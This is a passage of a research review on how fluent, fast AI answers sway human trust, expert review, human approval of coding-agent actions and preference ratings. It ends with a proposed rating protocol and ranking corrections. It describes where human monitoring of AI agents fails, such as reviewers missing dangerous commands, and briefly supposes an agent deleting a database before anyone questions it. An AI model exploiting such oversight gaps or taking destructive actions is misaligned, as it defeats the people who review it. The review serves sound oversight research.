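People don't always trust polished answers, because knowing that an AI wrote something can lower their trust in it. *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* describes an experiment by Reis and colleagues in which people read the same medical advice under different labels. They rated it as less reliable and less empathetic when it was attributed to an AI, or to a doctor working with one, than when it was attributed to a doctor alone. Zhang and colleagues cite similar research on news headlines, in which an AI label made headlines seem less accurate, even when they were true or written by people.

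But labels made little difference overall in a separate experiment, in which Shekar and colleagues told readers that medical answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by an AI. Readers did trust the accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the average rating of fabrications fell from 6.28 without a label to 5.04 with one, while that of true text rose from 5.78 to 6.70. But the topics were also swapped between the two conditions, so the labelled fabrications were about quantum computing and the labelled true text was about silk or matcha. The label may have helped people tell fabrications from true text, but the same pattern would appear if it did nothing and people rated text about quantum computing lower.

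A label that lowers trust in every AI answer would lead people to reject correct answers, and it may not even reduce overreliance on wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Spearing and colleagues in which measures against misinformation made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false articles.

Readers may also dislike prose that sounds like AI, as some reviewers of scientific papers perhaps do, but only if they recognize it. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, readers guessed correctly about half the time whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, no better than chance. Those answers were only about 40 words long, though, and people who now read AI text every day may be better at spotting it. Some people also tire of long AI text, whatever its style. About a tenth of those who saw full reasoning in the logic experiment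 found it too long or confusing, and one asked the assistant to "dumb it down".

People do react to mistakes they can see. When Sun, Wei and colleagues paired some answers with reasoning that contained an obvious error, acceptance fell from 94% to 86%. In their example, the reasoning placed Miami in California but still correctly concluded that the city is not on the West Coast. Rejecting that answer because of the faulty reasoning would have been a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar problem over longer periods, in which people who have seen a system fail go on to ignore its good advice.

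Users might still learn from experience which kinds of answers to doubt. The hiring experiment could not test this, because the researchers didn't tell participants whether their predictions were right. In ordinary life, people discover some mistakes quickly, such as an error in a recipe, and others late or never.

### When more confidence changes a decision

Polish can change a decision only if the person would otherwise have decided differently. Steyvers's participants knew little about the questions and usually chose the AI's answer, so extra confidence could change few of their choices. In the hiring experiment, displayed reasoning raised agreement with the AI by one or two points when people had no more information than it did, but by about four when they had information it lacked. Polish may therefore do the most harm to people with some relevant knowledge, because it can lead them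 to abandon correct judgments.

How hard an answer is to check probably matters too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators rated answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and missed more well-written errors. The rating forms also changed between rounds, so harder tasks may not be the only cause.

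The stakes in these experiments were low. Participants in the hiring study could earn at most $6 from their predictions, and those in the medical studies weren't ill. Someone deciding whether to go to hospital might check an answer much more carefully, or might be too frightened or hurried to check it.

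## Are expert and safety reviewers protected?

Expert and safety reviewers catch many AI mistakes but also miss many. In one experiment, radiologists accepted between 25% and 80% of an AI's wrong diagnoses, depending on how it presented them. In another, people approving commands for an AI coding agent stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven. Neither experiment varied polish alone, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies polish or latency in real safety review.

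### What each reviewer sees

The last column of this table lists possibilities rather than measured effects.

| Reviewer | What they see | What a fluent presentation could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor checking AI advice | The patient's symptoms and scans, and the AI's diagnosis, often with reasons | A diagnosis that doesn't fit the scan |
| Engineer reviewing AI-written code | The changed code, a description of it and test results | A fault that the tests don't cover |
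| Scientific referee | A paper, perhaps its data and code, and sometimes an AI's comments on it | An analysis that doesn't do what the text says |
| Safety-test grader | A model's answers, and perhaps its reasoning | A dangerous or false answer on a subject the grader doesn't know |
| Person approving an agent's actions | A proposed command, and perhaps the agent's reason for it | An effect that goes beyond what the user asked for |

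### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and one or two scans. Some worked without AI, and the others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The ranges in the table cover both cases where the AI's explanation was right and those where it was wrong.

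| What the AI gave | Average length | Correct diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 209 words | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 91–94% | 30% |

The two long formats had very different effects, so length can't explain these results. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also diagnosed 12.2 percentage points more cases correctly than those without AI, while the other formats didn't reliably improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues think the radiologists could check each step against what they knew, whereas a list of five diagnoses seemed to cover every possibility. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, seeing the reasoning led people to abandon their own better judgments.

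The formats are hard to compare directly because the groups saw different mistakes. GPT-4 got four cases wrong when it reasoned step by step, but its first choice was wrong in seven cases when it gave a list. Some of these mistakes may have been more convincing than others. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. GPT-4 alone also scored higher than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists lost more accuracy by overruling correct diagnoses than they gained by catching wrong ones.

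Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often doctors make the same mistakes as an AI without having seen its advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who had not seen it.

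The 17-point difference could have arisen by chance, though it is large enough to matter if real. Overall, the assistant helped doctors include the right diagnosis in their list of up to three, raising the share of consultations in which they did so from 62.3% to 74.6%. The research team included a member from Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Training in how AI fails doesn't prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group saw its ordinary suggestions, and the other saw deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and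 76.1% in the second. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 29 percentage points lower.

NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research, called this danger a "fluency trap" and reported that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. But both groups received ChatGPT's suggestions, which differed only in whether they contained errors. The trial shows that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but it didn't test whether fluency made the wrong advice more persuasive. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

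### What experience adds

An AI can mislead experts without writing any prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

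All the groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so experience helped only when the AI was wrong. The AI gave only a category, with no fluent or confident wording, so the effect can be large without polish. Polish might still add to the effect, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

Experts can compare an AI's answer with what they already know. They may also know how common a condition is, which is hard to learn from a persuasive paragraph. Suppose that 1 in 100 patients with a certain symptom has a rare disease, and that an AI names the disease for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Among 10,000 patients, it will name the disease for 90 who have it and 495 who don't. The chance that a patient given this diagnosis has the disease is therefore

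$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\%$$

A doctor who knows how rare a disease is will look for other evidence, however good the explanation sounds, but a newcomer may not realize it is needed.

Several medical studies fit this account. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI diagnoses of rare blood diseases helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased AI answers greatly reduced this benefit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that junior doctors and non-specialists more often agree with wrong AI output. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check.

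*A large language model for complex cardiology care* is more encouraging. In a randomized trial, general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, and reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified such hallucinations, and working with AMIE led to fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% figure excludes any hallucinations they missed.

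Care and knowledge may also explain why Hosking and colleagues found many more factual errors than their crowd workers did. Even a specialist has less protection outside familiar material. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some were impressed that an AI had found faults by reading the papers' code, which they said a human referee would be unlikely to do. One thought an AI's criticism seemed correct but couldn't be certain because they hadn't read all of the code. Another checked a criticism with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. These comments show how specialists cope with claims they can't easily verify, but not what share of false claims they accept.

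### Engineers and passing tests

Engineers, unlike most reviewers, can run the work they are judging, but they can rely too much on the results. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 17 experienced developers described AI-written code as hard to review, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The student programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment could also run tests, but they still approved many incorrect programs.

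Knowing that an AI wrote the code doesn't seem to make engineers review it much more thoroughly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written and changed how they read it but, contrary to their intentions, did not review it more thoroughly overall.

It is less clear whether faulty AI code gets past reviewers more often than faulty human code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, at one company. If reviewers had been too lenient with AI-written changes, the developers who submitted them should have had to fix more bugs afterwards. Developers submitted a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-labelled change, but they also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier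 in general. The study could not establish whether a later fix concerned the same code, so this is weak evidence that reviewers were careful.

Public records of code review are also a poor measure of how many errors people catch. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares comments on human and AI pull requests, and counts any request without comments as unreviewed. An engineer who reads a change closely and approves it without comment looks the same in these records as one who never opened it.

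### Speed as workload

For an ordinary user, a fast answer means a shorter wait. For a reviewer, it can mean a longer queue. If an agent proposes 200 actions an hour and one person must approve them all, that person has

$$\frac{3600 \text{ seconds}}{200 \text{ actions}} = 18 \text{ seconds per action}$$

If an agent sends a reviewer 200 messages an hour, the reviewer has an average of 18 seconds for each. If a proper check takes a minute, the reviewer can check only 60, and the other 140 must wait or go through with little or no scrutiny. Doubling the agent's speed cuts the time per message to 9 seconds, even if the messages look exactly the same. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise warn that skilled professionals may rely on plausible but wrong output when they lack time to evaluate it.

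Checking an AI-drafted clinical note can take longer than drafting it. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that AI tools drafted notes on a 15-minute appointment in about a minute. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. The editing is worthwhile, since human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be harder to catch than false statements because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

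Doctors vary widely in how much they edit AI-drafted notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers 960 such notes from real clinics. Doctors typically changed 9% of the words, but averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of the notes untouched. An untouched note might be accurate or unread, so editing rates can't show how many errors remained.

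Approval rates have the same weakness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of requests for permission, such as requests to run a command or change a file. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't show that users were careless, because if only 1 command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's written plans, so well-written text doesn't guarantee approval, though they may have rejected many of these plans because they wanted something different, not because they saw a danger.

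To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the company was evaluating them, but not on what, and approving the command did no harm. Only 143 of them (13.6%) stopped it.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic says this is because approving becomes a habit. But each person saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have worked faster or less carefully from the start. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose.

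Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was testing its own automated replacement for human approval, which stopped 89% of the same commands. The published results don't include how often testers wrongly refused safe commands. The comparison is also based on how many requests people had seen, not how quickly the requests arrived. We can therefore only infer, though reasonably, that a faster agent would make the same reviewer miss more.

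### A fast, inaccurate assistant and a slow, accurate one

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing speed itself. Seventeen people watched a virtual night-time landscape from a drone's viewpoint and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object on the ground was a target. A coloured marker showed an AI's opinion. A fast AI responded immediately and was right 78% of the time, while a slow AI took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

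| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice produces blind compliance, while a delay lets people form their own view first. They also simulated teams of eight by combining the responses of individuals, who never worked together or discussed a decision. When the AI was wrong, teams with the fast AI reached 74% accuracy and teams with the slow AI reached 100%, because people misled by the slow AI shared fewer mistakes.

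The experiment can't isolate speed, because the slow AI was also more accurate. Some people may have answered before the slow AI's marker changed colour, so they never saw its mistakes. The paper also describes the conditions inconsistently. It reports that visibility was equally poor throughout, but elsewhere that half of the blocks had a low workload and half a high one. If the second description is right, workload may have caused part of the difference.

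Even if the delay did help people resist bad advice, it may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when the doctors saw them before forming a view, but made little difference afterwards. The drone results also concern a delay of about a second in a task that allowed 2.5 seconds, so they can't show how an engineer would react to a 20-second wait for a page of code.

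### What carries over to safety review

Approving an agent's actions is the only kind of safety review with direct figures, and even that has been studied little. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that no earlier study had examined how developers decide on individual permission requests from coding agents as they arise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an action can do damage that never appears in the finished code. Little is known about whether people who read an agent's code carefully are equally careful about its actions. Nobody seems to have published comparable error-detection rates for people who grade safety tests.

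Anthropic's test of an automated reviewer offers one hint that an agent's own account of its work can affect review. The reviewer did worse when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. It was an AI model, so people may react differently.

Some findings from other professions probably apply to safety graders. Doctors gave worse answers after seeing wrong suggestions, so a grader who first sees an AI's proposed verdict may well do worse when that verdict is wrong. Graders with heavy workloads are also likely to miss more, and an automated score could reassure them the way passing tests reassure engineers. All three are inferences from findings on other tasks.

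The radiologists' success with step-by-step reasoning is less certain to carry over to people who grade AI answers. The radiologists could compare the reasoning with a scan, while someone grading an answer about advanced chemistry may have no reference answer and know too little chemistry to judge the steps. Knowing base rates may also help less, because a new model can fail in ways that earlier ones did not. A grader who passes a harmful answer may never find out, which makes it hard to learn from mistakes.

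Safety reviewers might also do better than the people in these studies. The doctors were trying to diagnose patients, while a safety grader expects the model to fail and looks for the failure. Graders can often take more time, repeat a test or ask the model about a suspicious claim. The cardiologists found that AMIE would correct something it had made up when they asked about it. Someone approving an agent's actions may not get the chance to ask, because the agent can delete a database before anyone questions what it is doing.

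## Which rating procedures reduce the distortion?

Showing two answers at the same moment removes differences in delivery between them. Giving raters quotations from sources can help them judge facts, at least until they become practised. Rewriting answers in one style, making raters pause, and warning them about mistakes have had mixed results. Termignon and colleagues think many of these biases come from ordinary human judgement, which makes them hard to eliminate while collecting votes. A good procedure should therefore also measure the remaining bias.

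### Equal delivery

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for comparing models inside a code editor. When a developer pauses, two models each suggest how the code should continue. The system holds back the faster suggestion until the slower one is ready, then shows both together, one above the other in random order. The developer accepts one with a keystroke, which counts as a vote, or ignores both and keeps typing.

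If one model takes half a second and the other takes two, the developer sees both suggestions after two seconds and can't tell which model was quicker, so speed can't give either one an advantage. Arena compared the models' scores with their typical speeds and reported that people don't necessarily prefer faster models. But users never experienced a difference in speed within a pair, so the scores can't show whether people like speed, only that the faster models didn't clearly write the code people preferred.

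Showing both answers at the same time makes everyone wait for the slower model. Developers were less likely to accept either suggestion after a longer wait, so slow pairs produced fewer votes. Chi and colleagues reduced the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds by pairing fast models more often. The delay is a bigger problem on a chat site, where one answer might take 10 seconds and the other a minute. Paid raters don't have to wait if the researchers generate the answers beforehand.

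The researchers still have to choose a schedule for showing the text. At 25 tokens a second, a 200-token answer finishes after 8 seconds and a 400-token answer after 16. To finish at the same time, the longer answer would have to stream twice as fast. Showing both answers in full at once avoids this problem. It also seems fair, since neither side had an advantage in the French replays when both answers appeared at once.

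Even with equal delivery, people tend to choose the top suggestion. On Copilot Arena, 82% of accepted suggestions were the top one. According to Arena, people accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's suggestions 86.7% of the time in the top position and 23.4% in the lower one. For Gemini Flash, the figures were 85% and 12.8%. If each model appeared equally often in both positions, their overall rates would be about 55% and 49%. Random order keeps this habit from favouring either model, but the difference between their overall rates comes almost entirely from the minority of votes for the lower suggestion.

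### Equal style

Researchers can also rewrite all the answers in one style before anyone judges them. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) collected research proposals from 49 specialists in language technology and generated others with an AI. All the proposals followed the same template, with sections such as the motivation and the experiment plan. A language model then rewrote them in the same style, and one of the researchers checked that the human proposals had kept their content.

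Experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The test was too small to rule out a modest ability to tell them apart, but the rewriting seems to have removed the obvious clues. Seventy-nine experts then reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them, and rated the AI's ideas as more novel.

The ratings were a poor guide to results. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, and experts reviewed the finished work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI's ideas and 0.63 for the human ones. Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective than the human ones (6.00 against 4.83). Afterwards, they rated the AI's ideas slightly below the human ones (4.13 against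 4.78), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Style can't easily explain the AI's early lead, because the proposals had been rewritten to look alike. Reviewers were guessing whether an idea would work, and rewording the proposals couldn't give them that information. Matching style therefore helps most when raters have the information they need but might be distracted from it.

A language model may also correct an error or drop a qualification when it rewrites an answer, so someone has to compare every rewrite with its original. The researcher who checked the rewritten proposals knew which ones humans had written and compared only those with their originals. Rewriting also hides real differences in how well answers explain things. This is acceptable if raters are judging accuracy, but not if they are judging how helpful an answer is.

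### Checking claims first

Raters who give a single overall verdict can trade accuracy against style without noticing. In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), people and AI judges compared deliberately flawed answers and rated those with factual errors more favourably than those that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring qualities such as accuracy separately improved the AI judges' evaluations but not those of crowd workers.

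Raters may need to check particular claims against sources. Scoring accuracy separately doesn't give crowd workers any new information about the facts, and a good overall impression can still influence the accuracy score, as it may have done in Hosking's study.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared human and AI fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Careful raters had already established whether each sentence was accurate. Online workers who did their own research judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, while an AI fact-checker judged 87.7% correctly.

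The researchers then gave new groups of workers different parts of the AI's output. They focused on 280 sentences that the AI was unsure about and got right only 60.5% of the time. Workers who saw its search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, got 73.3% right, compared with about 69% without help. The quotations helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and did no measurable harm when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

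Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised workers' accuracy to 86% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. But workers did significantly worse than with no help on sentences the AI had judged wrongly, even though they had read several warnings that its output could mislead them.

Checking claims takes time. Without help, workers in the first round checked about 25 sentences an hour. Checking also works only for statements that a source can confirm or contradict, so raters can't use it to judge whether advice is wise or an explanation is clear.

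### A delay that gives raters time

Time pressure encourages raters to go by superficial features, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), so making them slow down might help. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) had people do simple visual tasks with advice from an algorithm. People followed good algorithms more, and bad ones somewhat less, when the algorithms responded more slowly. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own estimate with the algorithm's.

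That result differs from the one in Tan and colleagues' chatbot experiment, where a pause made answers seem more thoughtful. If a delay gives people time to think, they should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but if it only makes answers seem better, they should accept more of both. Tan and colleagues measured only impressions, so their results can't show whether the pause also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

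The difference may depend on what people do while they wait and what they think is causing the delay. People who can already see the problem can start solving it, while those watching a cursor may assume that the AI is working hard or, like some participants in the experiments by Efendić and colleagues, think less of it for being slow. A rating site can avoid both reactions by delaying the vote instead of the answer, because both answers are then on screen during the wait and neither model seems responsible for it.

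In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a wait and other ways of making people think, which they call *cognitive forcing*. Participants saw pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time offered suggestions. Some participants saw each suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

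When the AI was wrong, people in the cognitive forcing groups identified the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% of those who saw suggestions immediately. People without any AI did so 49% of the time, so cognitive forcing undid only part of the harm. Across all the meals, accuracy was almost the same with both kinds of AI help (57% and 56%). The forcing groups must therefore have lost nearly as much by doubting good suggestions as they gained by resisting bad ones.

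The experiment found no reliable difference among the three procedures (deciding first, clicking and waiting). It also can't show whether time to think helped on its own, because during the 30-second wait people saw a message that the AI was "processing the image", which suggested that it was making an effort.

Tests with language models have been less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written, some with planted errors. One group first answered questions about the assumptions behind each plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, and a third did both. The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often and the changes group accepted it most often, but neither differed reliably from people who got no questions.

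Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions works best. However, in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who were asked about assumptions were less likely than the control group to judge the work correctly. The paper describes the two analyses as consistent, so one of them may contain an error. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for any of the questions.

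Withholding part of the AI's help may work better for some tasks. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies, with 264 and 210 participants, in which people found the shortest route through a network or corrected short texts. Giving them only part of the explanation for a suggestion made them less likely to rely on wrong suggestions.

### Warnings and disclosure

Warnings can help only if people can discount a misleading cue once they know about it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 people, who answered two law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answers. Some got advice that ended with a reminder to verify it, some got advice with uncertain words highlighted, and some got an argument that left them to work out the recommended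 answer.

The researchers divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. If a warning lowers the first rate from 80% to 60% and the second from 60% to 45%, the ratio stays at 1.33, so people have become more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

Most of the results followed this pattern. The reminder did improve the ratio on the admission questions, but no method improved it for the jars. Bo and colleagues suspect that people would stop noticing a reminder they saw every day, whereas each participant in this experiment answered only four questions.

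These warnings concerned wrong advice in general, not speed or polish. A specific warning, such as "Long answers are not always better", might help. But raters could overcorrect and penalize good long answers, much as readers of the faint printout overcorrected. It seems less risky to tell raters that software controls how text appears, as in the experiment Chen and colleagues proposed, because this doesn't suggest which answer to prefer.

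### Known answers and feedback

Researchers often mix in questions whose answers they already know, to find raters who aren't paying attention. These questions can also reveal a bias towards polish, but only if the right answer isn't usually the better-looking one. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people tended to prefer the answers that the researchers had designed to be better, but those answers were also usually longer, so someone who always chose the longer answer would have looked like a good judge. About 66% of people's advantage over guessing was associated with length.

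A better set would have the polished answer wrong in half the pairs and the plain answer wrong in the other half. If raters catch 80% of errors in plain answers but only 60% in polished ones, polish is making errors harder for them to notice. Spreading these pairs through each session would also show whether raters become less careful. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotation conditions may change how the same person judges, which a test at the start would miss.

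The balance matters even more if raters learn the correct answers afterwards. In Unkelbach's colour experiment, people learned from feedback to treat easy reading as a sign that a statement was false. Raters who got feedback only on polished answers with hidden mistakes might similarly learn to distrust good writing.

Practice seems to help. Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of workers and found that unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, though this may be partly because better workers were more likely to stay. By then, the AI's quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made workers less accurate. A team that trains its raters therefore needs to keep testing whether the tools it gives them still help.

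### Critiques and model judges

An AI can also point out an answer's faults. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and reported that having an AI criticize its own output helps reduce overreliance. But a critique is also fluent AI text and can be wrong. Jain and colleagues describe earlier research on CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

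In their own experiment, Jain and colleagues showed some workers two AI arguments, one that a sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. This avoided the harm of showing workers a single wrong verdict, but it didn't make them more accurate than workers who had no help.

Replacing raters with an AI judge removes any effect of waiting but can strengthen the effect of polish. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and lists. On 30 of these pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and two people chose it 57% of the time on average.

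The paper treats the human result as evidence that formatting gave no real advantage in readability. With only 60 human judgements, though, the true figure could be between about 45% and 70%. People may have a moderate preference for formatting that most of the judges exaggerate.

Rewriting answers before judging them only partly removes the distortion. AI judges tend to favour their own answers, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that rewriting those answers in a humorous style reduced one model's measured bias from 8.4% to 5.9%. For *RealMath-Eval* (2026), researchers rewrote in a standard format 72 student solutions that an AI judge had severely misgraded. The judge still severely misgraded 88.9% of them, so untidy presentation was not its main difficulty.

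A team can also use a small set of human ratings to correct an AI judge's scores, as Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*. But if polish misled the human raters, the corrected scores will have the same bias.

### A protocol for 500 pairs

Suppose a team wants to know which of two models answers 500 factual questions more accurately. It hires 15 raters, who each judge 100 pairs of answers, so every pair gets three votes. The plan below combines the more promising procedures, but the combination is untested.

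1. **Prepare the answers.** The team generates all 1,000 answers beforehand and picks 400 pairs at random for the main comparison. A language model rewrites these in one plain style. A checker who doesn't know which model wrote each answer compares it with the original and corrects any change in content.
2. **Train the raters.** They judge 20 practice pairs with known answers and get feedback. The polished answer is wrong in half of these pairs and the plain one in the other half. Raters get no more feedback until the end, so that their standards don't change because of it.
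3. **Start with the question.** Before seeing either answer, the rater writes down one thing that a correct answer should include.
4. **Check claims.** The rater sees one claim from each answer, in random order and without knowing which answer it came from. Search results and quotations appear beside each claim, but no AI verdict does. The three raters check different claims, so together they cover six per pair.
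5. **Show the answers.** Both appear in full at the same moment, with the sides chosen at random. Voting opens after 100 seconds, enough time to read two 300-token answers at 6 tokens a second.
6. **Vote.** The rater says which answer is more accurate, or chooses "equal" or "can't judge", with no penalty for using either option.

Each rater also gets ten extra pairs with known answers, balanced like the practice pairs and spread through the work.

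The team uses the other 100 pairs to measure how much speed and polish still affect the raters. It writes a polished and a plain version of each answer, with the same claims in both. For each rater, a computer randomly picks which answer in a pair to show polished and which to show plain. It separately picks at random which answer to stream and which to show all at once. Everything else stays the same.

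Because the choice is random, the polished answer is no more likely to be the better one. It should win about half the votes if polish has no effect, so the bias is

$$\text{style bias} = \frac{\text{votes for the polished answer}}{\text{votes that name a winner}} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The team calculates the delivery bias in the same way, using votes for the streamed answer. Here are invented results, assuming that all 300 votes name a winner:

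| | Polished answer wins | Plain answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Polished answer streams, plain one appears at once | 93 | 57 |
| Plain answer streams, polished one appears at once | 72 | 78 |

The polished answer wins 165 votes, or 55%, so the style bias is 5 percentage points. The streamed answer wins 171 votes (93 + 78), or 57%, so the delivery bias is 7 points. With 300 votes, the margin of error is about 6 points. The team can therefore conclude that streaming affects these raters but can't be sure that polish does. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take nearly 1,100 votes.

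The polished versions should match the style of ordinary chatbot answers. This team's instructions to raters shouldn't mention formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues told raters to pay close attention to both content and formatting and to justify their choices in detail, which may have made them react to style differently from casual voters.

Checking claims would take the most time. The plan requires 3,000 checks, which would take about 120 hours at the rate in Jain and colleagues' first round, or 230 hours at the slower rate in their last. Reading and voting would add about 75 hours at three minutes a pair. If that is too long, the team could check claims for a random 100 of the main pairs and see whether the checks change the votes.

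## Can the distortion be removed from the data afterwards?

Although a site can't collect millions of past votes again under better conditions, analysts can adjust its ranking for differences in style and delivery. This works well for differences the site created, such as those caused by replaying a stored answer. Adjusting for length and structure is riskier, because a longer or better organized answer may also contain more information.

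### Adding terms to the ranking formula

The Bradley-Terry formula can include a term for delivery as well as one for length:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma z + \delta d)}}$$

As before, *r* is a model's rating, and *γz* is what A gains when its answer is *z* standard deviations longer. In the new term, *δ* is the effect of a replay, and *d* is 1 if the site replayed only A's answer from storage, −1 if it replayed only B's, and 0 otherwise. Fitting the equation to the votes estimates *γ*, *δ* and the ratings together.

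Suppose A and B are equally good, A's answers are one standard deviation longer than B's, and *γ* is 0.5. A then wins 62% of the votes, and the basic formula gives it a rating lead of 0.5. The extended formula attributes that 0.5 to length and gives A and B equal ratings.

A regression can separate the effect of length from a difference in ratings only if the gap in length varies. If A's answers were always one standard deviation longer than its opponent's, a rating lead of 0.5 with no length effect would fit the votes as well as a tie with a length effect of 0.5. But suppose A wins 62% of votes when its answer is one standard deviation longer, 50% when the lengths match and 38% when its answer is one standard deviation shorter. Only the tie with a length effect of 0.5 fits all three figures. The estimate therefore depends on comparing a model's longer answers with its shorter ones, and the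 longer answers may have needed the extra length.

### What a replay costs in rating points

Leaderboards usually convert ratings to the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a model that wins a share *p* of its votes against an opponent,

$$\text{lead in points} = 400 \times \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

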